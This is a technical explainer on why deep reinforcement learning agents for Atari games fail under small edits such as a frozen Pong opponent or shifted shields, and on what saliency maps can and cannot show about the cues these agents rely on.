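The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because enemies on the timetable jump back to their scheduled places and so were near the player only for an instant, while the others surrounded it. A competent player without a jump button might also have died quickly. A fairer test would start the enemies at their usual distance and compare the timetable with random turns, since random enemies don't hunt the player and are not obviously more dangerous. With the usual starting positions, the agent could still collect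 points early on but ran into trouble later as the enemies closed in.

### New angles and layouts in Breakout

Trained agents can also cope well with an edit. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball in Breakout at 72 different angles, five degrees apart, and tested a PPO agent that had seen only a few of them at the start of a game. It returned the ball from most angles, though its scores varied a lot. When the ball flew horizontally, it bounced between the side walls forever because Breakout has no gravity, so no player could have scored. When the ball flew straight up, the agent sometimes kept hitting it with the exact centre of the paddle, which sent it back along the same line, and the game made no progress.

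This result fits the earlier suggestion that agents tolerate changes in things that varied during training. The ball moves all over the screen in ordinary play, and a new launch angle adds no unfamiliar object.

Another test concerned tunnelling, the best-known strategy in Breakout. A player who clears one column of bricks can send the ball through the gap to bounce along the top of the wall, where it removes many bricks quickly. Agents often do this, and observers have credited them with planning it. Tosch and colleagues tested this claim by removing all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would complete the tunnel. They repeated the test for every brick in the wall and measured how long the agent took to remove the remaining brick.

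An agent that aimed for the nearly finished tunnel should have finished it quickly wherever it was, or at least about equally quickly on both sides of the screen. The PPO agent cleared one column near the centre very fast and the column to its left a little more slowly, but most other bricks took much longer, all about the same time. It seemed to hit the ball to the same few places whatever the wall looked like, so at least for this agent, a tunnel was more likely a by-product of habitual shots than a goal.

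Kansky and colleagues had already built variants of Breakout for *Schema Networks* (2017) to test how well a learned policy generalises. Witty and colleagues cite that work as evidence that an agent with a suitable representation of the game can handle states much like their unreachable ones. Changes to the layout of Breakout are generally not cosmetic. A higher paddle has less time to reach a falling ball, and an extra wall blocks shots that used to hit bricks. A low score may therefore mean only that the game has become harder.

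### Pong with a frozen opponent

The opponent in Pong follows a simple rule: it moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below. If $b_t$ is the height of the ball at time $t$ and $e_t$ the height of the opponent's paddle, a simplified version of the rule is

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + v \cdot \text{sign}(b_t - e_t),$$

where $v$ is the speed of the paddle. Unless the ball rises or falls faster than $v$, the paddle stays close to it, so $e_t$ is a good estimate of $b_t$. An agent can therefore learn where to put its own paddle by looking at the opponent, which is a much larger object than the ball. The cue works throughout training, but the opponent's position is not what makes a move correct. Only the ball has to be hit.

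HackAtari includes a variant that removes this cue when the agent needs it. The program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory. While the ball is flying towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's height to its old value, so the opponent stands still. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

Each score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The last column of the table gives the performance change, calculated with a random-play score of −20.6 on both versions.

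| Agent | Standard game (95% interval) | Frozen opponent (95% interval) | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) | −86% |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) | −70% |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) | −93% |
| M-DQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) | −89% |

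A score of −15 corresponds to losing by 21 points to 6, so the agents missed many balls that they would normally have returned.

The variant is not too difficult. PPO agents trained on it for *HackAtari* averaged 18.1 points, slightly more than the 16.0 that other PPO agents reached on the standard game. Those other agents fell to −12.6 against the frozen opponent, so two separate sets of PPO agents showed the same collapse. People in the study by Blüml and colleagues lost on both versions but did a little better on the variant, scoring −12.2 compared with −15.2 on the standard game.

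Failure against a frozen opponent is stronger evidence of a shortcut than failure after a recolouring. An agent that fails when the ball turns red may have been using the ball correctly and can no longer detect it. In the frozen game, the ball and the agent's own paddle keep their colour, shape and motion, so an agent that chose its moves from those two objects alone would play as well as before. Five of the six agents played worse, so their play must depend on the opponent.

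The agent could depend on the opponent in a different way from the one Blüml and colleagues describe. A motionless opponent far from an approaching ball is rare in ordinary Pong, and four such images in a row are even rarer. The network may respond badly to that unfamiliar combination even if it never used the opponent to estimate the ball's height. *HackAtari* cites an earlier experiment in which agents also failed to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden, but a missing paddle is just as unfamiliar.

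The frozen opponent may also change how rallies unfold. Agents that have learned one winning shot against the normal opponent may seldom face a long rally, so if that shot stops working, they have to return balls at angles they have hardly practised. This could explain some of the missed balls, though PPO's success with new angles in Breakout suggests that unfamiliar angles alone don't cause a collapse.

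The frozen game itself offers a way to decide between these explanations. Researchers could record the height $p$ that the agent's paddle has when the ball arrives and fit

$$p = c + \beta b + \gamma e,$$

where $b$ is the height of the ball, $e$ is the height at which the opponent stopped and $c$ is a constant. In the standard game $b$ and $e$ are too closely linked to separate their effects. In the frozen game they vary independently enough. If the agent uses the opponent as a stand-in for the ball, $\gamma$ should be clearly positive, and the agent should miss in the direction of the opponent's height. If the picture merely confuses the network, $\gamma$ should be near zero and the misses should show no such pattern. The published scores don't include this measurement.

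IMPALA lost only three points, and its two intervals overlap. It trained against the same helpful opponent, so training on Pong doesn't always make a network depend on that cue. PPO agents that received object masks instead of the screen also kept most of their score, with 12 points on the variant. But IMPALA was weaker than most of the others on the standard game, winning by only nine points, so it may have learned a different way of playing.

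### Shields moved by one or three pixels

One edit to Space Invaders is close to the border between a visual change and a change to the game. The player's cannon moves along the bottom of the screen under three shields, which stop shots from both the player and the invaders. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields one or three pixels to the right. This alters which shots get through but hardly affects how the game plays. Random play averaged 138 points with the shields in their usual place, 118 after the one-pixel shift and 126 after the three-pixel shift, and these differences are within the margin of error.

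| Agent | Usual place | One pixel | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,173 | 1,314 | 475 |
| PPO | 1,406 | 1,533 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 11,514 | 10,415 | 8,252 |
| i-DQN | 3,225 | 3,853 | 1,037 |
| M-DQN | 6,183 | 2,863 | 820 |

The shift is even smaller in the image that reaches the network. Shrinking the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84 reduces a one-pixel shift to about half a pixel and a three-pixel shift to about 1.6 pixels. After the one-pixel shift, only the brightness along the edges of the shields should differ noticeably.

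DQN lost 70% of its advantage over random play after a one-pixel shift and 91% after a three-pixel shift. Its scores on the standard game varied widely, so the one-pixel loss is only just outside the margin of error, but the three-pixel loss is far outside it. i-DQN and M-DQN also lost most of their scores after a three-pixel shift. The declines for PPO and IMPALA are within the margin of error, and the people who played the three-pixel variant did about as well as before.

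The agents that did worse may have learned to fire from exact spots beside a shield, so a small shift in the shield blocked their shots. Or the shields' edges, in their new positions, may have disrupted the network, as the added rectangle did in Breakout. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing only the image, drawing the shields three pixels to the right while leaving their positions in the game's memory unchanged. If DQN then kept its score, blocked shots would be the more likely cause.

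Removing the shields also hints at how agents use them. In Toybox's version of the game, Tosch and colleagues' agent stayed in the same parts of the screen whether all the shields were present, only one or none, so it didn't seem to seek cover. In *HackAtari*, PPO agents averaged 724 points with shields and 496 without, while agents trained without shields reached 1,181. An agent that has adapted to the game without shields can therefore score more, but the original agents failed to take advantage of the change.

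### Easier games

Many agents also do badly on variants that make a game easier. With all the cars in Freeway stopped, DQN fell from 27 points to 0 and PPO from 31 to 8, while people improved from 18 to 36. A network that has learned to wait for nearby cars to pass might keep waiting beside a stopped one, though the scores alone can't confirm this. IMPALA's score rose slightly, from 33 to 35. Simplification sometimes helps agents a great deal. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, but PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

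## Do saliency maps show which pixels an agent depends on?

A saliency map can show that altering some part of a frame changes the network's output, but it can't show what the network uses that part for or whether the agent could play without it. Researchers like saliency maps because making them requires only a trained network and some frames from a game. In one experiment, the maps revealed a cue that wasn't apparent from the agents' scores. But when researchers edited games to test people's interpretations of saliency maps, the results didn't support most of them.

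### Blurring the screen patch by patch

The best-known method for Atari agents comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018). They trained A3C agents that received one greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels at a time and had an LSTM layer, much like the Breakout agent of Gamrian and Goldberg. To make a map for the frame at time $t$, they did the following:

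1. Run the network on the frame and record its outputs.
2. Blur a small round patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$, leaving the rest of the frame and all earlier frames unchanged.
3. Run the network again and measure how far the outputs moved.
4. Repeat for patches all over the screen, and colour each location by the size of the change.

The blurred frame is

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j),$$

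where $I_t$ is the original frame, $A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M(i,j)$ is highest at the chosen pixel and fades out around it, with a standard deviation of five pixels.

An A3C network has two kinds of output, so there are two maps. If $\pi_u$ stands for the raw action scores that the network converts into probabilities, $V$ for its estimate of future reward, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the sequence of frames with the last one blurred, the map values are

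$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\big)^2.$$

Suppose three actions have raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The map value at the ball is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^2 + 0.4^2 + 0^2) = 0.40.$$

If blurring another patch raised all three scores by 1, the value there would be 1.5, almost four times as high. But the action probabilities would not change, because they depend only on the differences between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because the maps came out sharper. As a result, a bright patch may have no influence on what the agent does.

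They chose a blur because covering a patch with a grey square, the simpler method, adds new edges and a new shade to the picture. This is a serious concern with Atari agents, since adding one rectangle was enough to ruin the play of Gamrian and Goldberg's agents. A blur changes the picture less, but the game never draws blurred balls, so the network's response to one may partly reflect how unfamiliar the picture is.

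### Agents with the answer on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their saliency maps could be used to detect an agent that scores well for the wrong reason. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to take. They then trained one set of agents to predict the expert's policy from these frames. They trained a control set the same way but with random values in the hint pixels, so those agents had to use the game itself.

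After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, highlighting the hint pixels for the agents with real hints.

The maps also helped non-experts judge which agent was more robust. Thirty-one students watched videos of one agent from each set playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent as more robust rose from 35% to 58%, and the share who picked the agent with real hints fell from 48% to 26%.

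This was an easy test for a saliency map. The hint pixels never moved, sat apart from the game's objects and contained the whole answer. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the cue themselves. In an ordinary game, nobody knows in advance what the right map would look like.

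The saliency maps that Greydanus and colleagues made of an ordinary Pong agent are hard to interpret. As the ball approached, the agent's paddle was bright and the ball was dark. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to its opponent and was exploiting a deterministic game with a precise series of moves. But they blurred only the latest frame, and the LSTM layer could still hold the ball's course from earlier ones, so the ball could be dark even if the agent had relied on it a moment before. When they shrank the values in the LSTM's memory by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. That fits the idea that the agent was using its memory of the ball, though they caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

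### Turning a map into a prediction

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps of deep reinforcement learning agents. Starting from 90 papers, they found 46 claims in 11 of them. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to check it.

One of the three cases came from generated game screens rather than a true saliency map. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) trained a second network to generate screens that would make an agent rate a given action highly. For Seaquest, where a submarine must surface for air, many of these screens showed almost no oxygen, whichever action they chose. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and when they let it play, it died mostly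 from suffocation. In another of the three cases, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it.

To make other claims testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrote them in a fixed form:

*certain objects are salient ⟹ the agent has learned a certain representation, resulting in a certain behaviour.*

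They then used Toybox, the rewritten Atari games, to edit the game state so that the picture changed but the relevant idea stayed the same. If the agent had learned that idea, the map should change accordingly. They tested A2C agents with three ways of making maps: Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, a method that measures how steeply the output changes with each pixel, and a method that paints over whole objects with the background colour.

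In Breakout, a gap in the wall of bricks lit up on the saliency map, but its brightness depended heavily on where it was. The bright gap had seemed to support the popular view that agents aim at tunnels. An agent that does so in general should respond to a tunnel anywhere. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, and also slid it sideways. The gap dimmed when they moved it left and brightened when they moved it right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern. Tosch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the behaviour of a PPO agent, which cleared nearly finished columns quickly in only a few places. An agent might still aim at a tunnel in its usual spot, but the maps don't show that it aims at tunnels wherever they appear.

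In saliency maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's sprite. One explanation was that the agent used the score to tell where it should be on its route, which would work because the game is deterministic. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every few steps, replaced it with random values, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes are cosmetic because the digits don't affect the enemies or the track.

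The agent's reward changed under all four edits, typically because it died early. The two edits that made the number jump about clearly harmed its play. The map had correctly marked pixels that mattered in this case, but its brightness didn't indicate how much harm an edit did, because the displayed number stayed about as bright on the map however badly the agent played. For maps made by painting over objects, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was at most 0.274, so brightness accounted for no more than $0.274^2 \approx 7.5\%$ of the variation in reward. The main text describes all but one of these weak correlations as statistically insignificant, while the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four.

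In Amidar, enemies seemed to get brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player, which suggested the agent had learned to detect and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured the correlation between distance and brightness in ordinary play, then moved the enemies closer to the player or farther away. The table gives the results for blur maps. A negative number means closer enemies were brighter.

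| Enemy | Correlation in ordinary play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

On these maps, closer enemies tended to be brighter, as people had thought, but the relationship was weak. When Atrey and colleagues changed the distance directly, the relationship remained statistically detectable only for the first enemy. In ordinary play, an enemy's distance changes together with its place on the board and the stage of the game, so one of those may have caused the brightness. On the maps made by painting over objects, moving the enemies had no detectable effect on the brightness of any of the five.

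None of the three explanations held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with experiments. We can't estimate what share of the other claims in the literature is wrong from three cases chosen by the researchers.

### Why a Pong map can't separate the ball from the opponent

A saliency map can look reassuring and still fail to reveal a problem. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps for PPO and DQN agents playing Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, the same objects a person would use, so the agents seemed to be playing for the right reasons. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

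The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 0.99 in the standard game, so an agent could use either to position its own paddle. Suppose it decides whether to move up or down from

$$u = w_b\,b + w_e\,e - p,$$

where $b$, $e$ and $p$ are the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and its own paddle. As long as $b \approx e$, all agents with $w_b + w_e = 1$ play almost identically. Both objects will light up on the map unless one of the weights is zero, so the map can't distinguish an agent that mainly follows the ball from one that mainly follows the opponent.

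Comparing the brightness of the two objects doesn't solve this. A blur can wipe out a tiny ball but leave a tall paddle easy to locate. Say the blur shifts the network's estimate of the ball's height by 10 pixels and its estimate of the opponent's height by 2. With $w_b = 0.2$ and $w_e = 0.8$, the map values are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 \times 10)^2 = 2.0 \quad\text{for the ball}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 2)^2 = 1.28 \quad\text{for the opponent}.$$

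The ball is brighter in the saliency map even though the opponent has four times the weight. An agent could also use the ball only to judge when to move and the opponent to judge where, and the map would still highlight all three objects.

The saliency maps had already suggested that the agents' play depends on the opponent in some way. Hiding the opponent confirms this and shows how much they depend on it, although part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar picture, as with the frozen opponent.

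### Attention during training and recoloured bricks

Most saliency-map studies examine a few frames from a finished agent. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead turned the maps into numbers and followed them throughout training. They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates the spread of possible future rewards. All the networks had the same design up to the output layer.

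Their main method was layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the network's output and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Beylier and colleagues then added up the shares for each object:

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{k} R_k(x) \sum_{p \in o} R^{(k)}_p(x).$$

Here $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ in the last hidden layer for image $x$, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the contribution of pixel $p$ to that unit. The last sum covers the pixels of object $o$. They used the same $N = 50$ images throughout, so any change in the result had to come from the network. The quantity $h(o)$, which they call the agent's attention to an object, is a share of relevance and doesn't imply anything like human attention.

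In Breakout, the shares of the bricks and the score display fell for all four algorithms, and those of the ball and paddle rose, before the agents started to score better. Later, the bricks' share climbed to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed near 20% for A2C and PPO. Skill alone does not explain this difference, since QR-DQN scored about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

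Every million training steps, Beylier and colleagues tested all the agents on two altered versions of Breakout. One had bricks of a different colour. The other, a control, had a different colour for the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. They measured the effect as

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{altered}} - r_{\text{standard}}}{r_{\text{standard}}},$$

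where $r$ is the average over ten games, so −1 means that the agent lost its entire score.

| Algorithm | Bricks' share of attention | Recoloured bricks | Recoloured score display and wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, PPO | about 20% | almost no loss | no measurable effect |
| DQN, QR-DQN | about 60% | loss approaching 100% | no measurable effect |

The agents with the most attention on the bricks were the ones that failed when the bricks changed. This is better evidence than a map alone, but the forty agents were trained with only four algorithms, so the comparison is effectively among four cases. If exactly two of the four algorithms were fragile for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one-in-six chance that they were the two with the highest brick share. The two fragile algorithms are also both value-based and learn from a replay memory, so attention is only one of several differences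 between them and the other two.

Beylier and colleagues varied the size of the replay memory from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps. Larger memories raised the bricks' share from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with smaller memories coped better with recoloured bricks. This supports the link within a single algorithm, though with only three agents per size. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so memory size can't be the whole explanation.

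In tests by Blüml and colleagues, PPO kept its score when all the bricks turned red, which agrees with these results. But their DQN agent also kept its score, so DQN agents are not always sensitive to the bricks' colour. They used a different DQN agent, and the new brick colours may have differed in brightness.

Changing an object can hurt an agent's play even if the object gets a small share of its attention. The shares are relative, so an agent with 60% on the bricks has at most 40% for everything else, even if it can't play without the ball. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, DQN and PPO both lost nearly all their points when the paddle and ball were red. Beylier and colleagues did not recolour the ball or paddle, which would have been the natural next test of their profiles.

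They found another link between attention and behaviour in their own two-ball version of Pong, using only A2C agents. In 100 trials where an agent could reach one ball or the other, it usually went for the ball with the larger share of attention. When they swapped the balls' colours and trained new agents, the pattern of attention stayed the same, so the colours had not caused it.

Three other saliency methods gave similar results in Breakout, though the shares differed. In the two-ball Pong, they placed more than 60% of the relevance on the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation placed most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues took this as support for their main method. But it supports the method only if the agents rely on objects, and Gamrian and Goldberg's agent failed because of a shape in the background. Some of the background's share may be spillover, since a blur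 centred beside the ball also blurs the ball.

### What a map can establish without an experiment

A bright patch on a blur map shows that blurring that spot in that frame changes the network's output, and that finding needs no further test. The patch can also be a good reason to suspect that the agent relies on an unwanted cue, as with the hint pixels and the score display in Amidar.

A dark patch establishes much less. If all the pixels around $(i,j)$ have the same value $c$, the blurred copy has that value too, and

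$$\Phi = c\,(1 - M) + c\,M = c.$$

Blurring an empty part of the screen doesn't change the frame, so the map value there is zero for any network. The empty middle of the Breakout screen is therefore always dark on a blur map, except near the ball. Gamrian and Goldberg added their rectangle in this area. A blur removes detail, so it can't show how an agent will respond to something new in an empty area.

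Recolouring an object differs from blurring it, so a network might tolerate a blurred paddle but not a red one. Finding out requires recolouring the paddle and letting the agent play whole games, because small changes in the network's output can add up over thousands of decisions or make no difference. To learn how the agent uses an object, researchers also have to move it independently of the objects that normally move with it.

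Systems whose workings are fully known may provide better tests of saliency methods. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the memory and screen of a standard emulator in 64 games. Researchers could use it to check whether a method correctly traces a pixel back to the byte or joystick input that produced it. A method that failed this test would be hard to trust on a trained agent, but passing wouldn't show that it works on a neural network, whose workings remain unknown.

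## Why does a cosmetic change defeat a trained policy?

In most cases, the most likely reason is that training never taught the network to ignore the new pixels. People often confuse this with two other explanations, that the agent has memorised particular pictures or sequences of moves, or that it relies on an irrelevant cue. Any of the three can explain a low score on an altered game, but they lead to different predictions about which changes do harm.

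| Explanation | What should lower the score | A finding that fits | A finding that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised moves | Upsetting the timing, but never the picture | The Brute fails with sticky actions | Every collapse after a recolouring |
| Memorised pictures | Any unfamiliar picture, even of familiar objects | Amidar agents stand still in edited positions | PPO returns the ball from new angles in Breakout |
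| An irrelevant cue | Removing or altering that cue | Pong agents lose to a frozen opponent | A rectangle that removes nothing ruins play in Breakout |
| Untrained features | Altering whatever never varied in training | The same rectangle ruins play, while PPO tolerates red bricks | i-DQN loses most of its score with red bricks |

Different explanations may hold for different agents, and one agent can have several of these weaknesses at once.

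### Memorised moves and sticky actions

When an ALE game has no added randomness, an agent can score well by playing a learned sequence of moves without regard to the screen. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls this open-loop behaviour. An algorithm called the Brute stores its past games as branches of a tree, follows the best branch found so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. It needs to try each branch only once because outcomes never vary. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

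Sticky actions break such sequences. If the agent chooses action $a_t$, the console carries out

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

usually with $\varsigma = 0.25$. The draw happens anew on each frame, so a new action starts on average $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$ of a frame late, or about 6 milliseconds. An agent that watches the screen can easily make up for that. But if a memorised sequence needs 100 changes of action to happen on exactly the right frame, it succeeds with a probability of only $0.75^{100} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}$.

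Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

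*Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow somewhat, but that Rainbow still scores higher than DQN.

The agents Blüml and colleagues tested had trained with sticky actions, so they can't have relied on fixed sequences of actions. They still lost nearly all their performance in Boxing when their boxer turned red.

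Sticky actions don't rule out memorisation, because an agent could look at every frame and still act well only in frames close to ones it has seen. But an agent that depended on exact pictures should also have failed on the flawed frames produced by Gamrian and Goldberg's translator, and their agent kept its score. A looser kind of memorisation, where the agent copes with small deviations but not large ones, is harder to distinguish from untrained features. That explanation also needs a way to decide which deviations are large, and the number of changed pixels doesn't provide one.

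### A cue that predicts progress

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, where the player earns reward by running to the right. Saliency maps highlighted the timer in the corner and clouds in the background. Both are irrelevant cues, but they correlate with progress because the timer advances and the scenery slides backwards as the player moves right.

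The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same as agents that saw the whole screen. When the researchers instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Training runs differed by about 40 points, so the gains are probably real, but they are small compared with the drop in reward between the training levels and the new ones. Much of that drop may come from the new layouts.

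Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting, where the agent connects reward with visual features that don't matter to the game. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes it from memorising good actions in states the agent has explored. An agent can respond sensibly to new situations in its own game and still depend on a signal that is meaningless in another game.

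The frozen opponent in Pong and the score display in Amidar fit this explanation well. The Breakout rectangle doesn't, because the agent can't have learned to use something that wasn't there during training, and every cue it did use was still on the screen. Song and colleagues distinguish their work from Gamrian and Goldberg's in a similar way, since the decorations in their own tests always carry information about progress and the Breakout shapes carry little or none.

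### Pixels that never change

An agent can be using the right objects and still be thrown off by something it has no use for. Imagine a very simple agent that moves right when

$$u = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

is positive and left when it is negative. Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, $w_i$ is its weight, and the bias $b$ is a fixed number that training also adjusts.

If pixel $j$ has the same brightness $c_j$ in every training image, its contribution $w_j c_j$ is also the same across images, so it acts as part of the bias. Training can determine the sum of $b$ and all such contributions, but not the individual weights. A large positive weight on one constant pixel does no harm if the bias offsets it. If the pixel is always black, $c_j = 0$ and the weight has no effect. Each learning step changes $w_j$ in proportion to $x_j$, which is always 0 for this pixel, so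 the weight keeps its random initial value.

The following numbers are constructed for illustration and don't come from a real agent. Suppose $u = 0.2$, so the agent is about to move right, which is correct. Somebody adds a shape that brightens 25 black pixels by 0.4 each, roughly the effect of painting them the brick red from the earlier greyscale example. If each of these pixels has a weight of −0.03, the preference shifts by

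$$25 \times 0.4 \times (-0.03) = -0.3,$$

and $u$ becomes −0.1. The agent now moves left, although the ball and paddle still contribute exactly what they did before. No single pixel is to blame, since each one shifts the preference by only 0.012.

The example assumes that all 25 weights have the same sign. If the signs were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the total would typically be about $\sqrt{25} \times 0.012 = 0.06$, too little to change the decision. The shape would then have to cover about 280 pixels, or 4% of an 84-by-84 image, for the total shift to typically reach 0.2.

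Convolutional layers make a common sign more likely. They apply the same filters all over the screen, so a filter that has learned to respond to the edges of a brick will also respond to the edges of a brick-sized rectangle. The later layers have separate weights for different parts of the screen, and the argument about constant inputs applies to them too. The units that cover the middle of the Breakout screen give nearly the same output throughout training, except when the ball passes. Training therefore teaches the later layers how to respond to a ball there, but not how to respond to a rectangle.

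This would explain why a small shape in an empty area can hurt performance more than a recoloured wall. It also explains why translation works so well, since the translator returns the constant pixels to their usual values. But it doesn't predict how badly a particular agent will fail. Weights that training doesn't constrain can happen to be harmless, so two agents with equal scores on the standard game may react very differently to the same shape.

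### Relevant and decorative parts of a picture

Song and colleagues put the problem into a general form. They keep one game and produce many versions of its picture,

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ supplies the relevant part of the picture, which is the same in every version. The function $g_\theta$ supplies the decoration, which also depends on the state, but in a way that varies with the version $\theta$. The function $h$ combines the two.

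They then study a case simple enough to solve. The state $s$ is a list of $n$ numbers, and the agent observes

$$o = \begin{bmatrix} W_c\, s \\ W_\theta\, s \end{bmatrix}, \qquad a = K o.$$

The matrix $W_c$ is fixed, $W_\theta$ is random and different in each version, and the agent learns $K$. Both matrices preserve all the information in $s$, so the agent could work out the right action from either part. If the right action is $a = Ps$, then every policy of the form

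$$K = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha P W_c^\top & (1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top \end{bmatrix}$$

chooses it perfectly in that version, whatever the value of $\alpha$. In a new version with decoration $W_{\theta'}$, the same policy gives

$$a = \alpha P s + (1-\alpha)\, P\, W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'}\, s.$$

The last term is now noise that averages to zero. Only a policy with $\alpha = 1$ works in every version, but the training scores don't favour it.

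For a task that lasts one step, Song and colleagues calculate where gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, ends up. If all weights start at zero and the agent trains on $m$ versions, their solution gives

$$\alpha = \frac{m}{m+1}.$$

Atari agents normally train on a single version of their game's picture. Half of the agent's control then comes from the decoration, whereas training on ten versions reduces that share to one eleventh.

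Real networks start with random weights, which adds a second error. Each learning step can change $K$ only along directions that occur in the training observations. With $n = 10$ state variables and $p = 1{,}000$ decorative values, one version covers 10 of the 1,010 directions, and ten versions cover 100. Along the rest, the weights never change from their starting values, like the weight on a pixel that is always black.

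Song and colleagues' formula gives the expected cost of both errors in a new version. Here, a perfect policy has a cost of 0, and doing nothing has a cost of 5. The calculation uses starting weights with a standard deviation of 1.

| Versions in training | Cost of relying on the decoration | Cost of leftover starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 50.0 |

So an agent can learn the training version perfectly and then do far worse than nothing in a new one, mostly because of weights that training never changed. But a standard deviation of 1 is large for those weights. The loss they cause is proportional to the square of their standard deviation, so at 0.1 it falls to about 0.75 for one version, and reliance on the decoration causes more of the loss. In this model, either the irrelevant cue or the untrained features can therefore be the main cause of failure.

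The calculation is greatly simplified. In it, relevant and decorative values occupy separate places in the observation, whereas recolouring a paddle changes the pixels that show where the paddle is. The calculation also leaves out the layers of a deep network, whose effects multiply.

### Tests with larger networks

Song and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect persists without these simplifications. When the same kind of linear task ran for many steps, the loss on new versions grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative values. Adding more linear layers reduced this loss, even though a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single layer can. Performance on new versions therefore depends on the path training takes as well as on how well the policy fits the training data.

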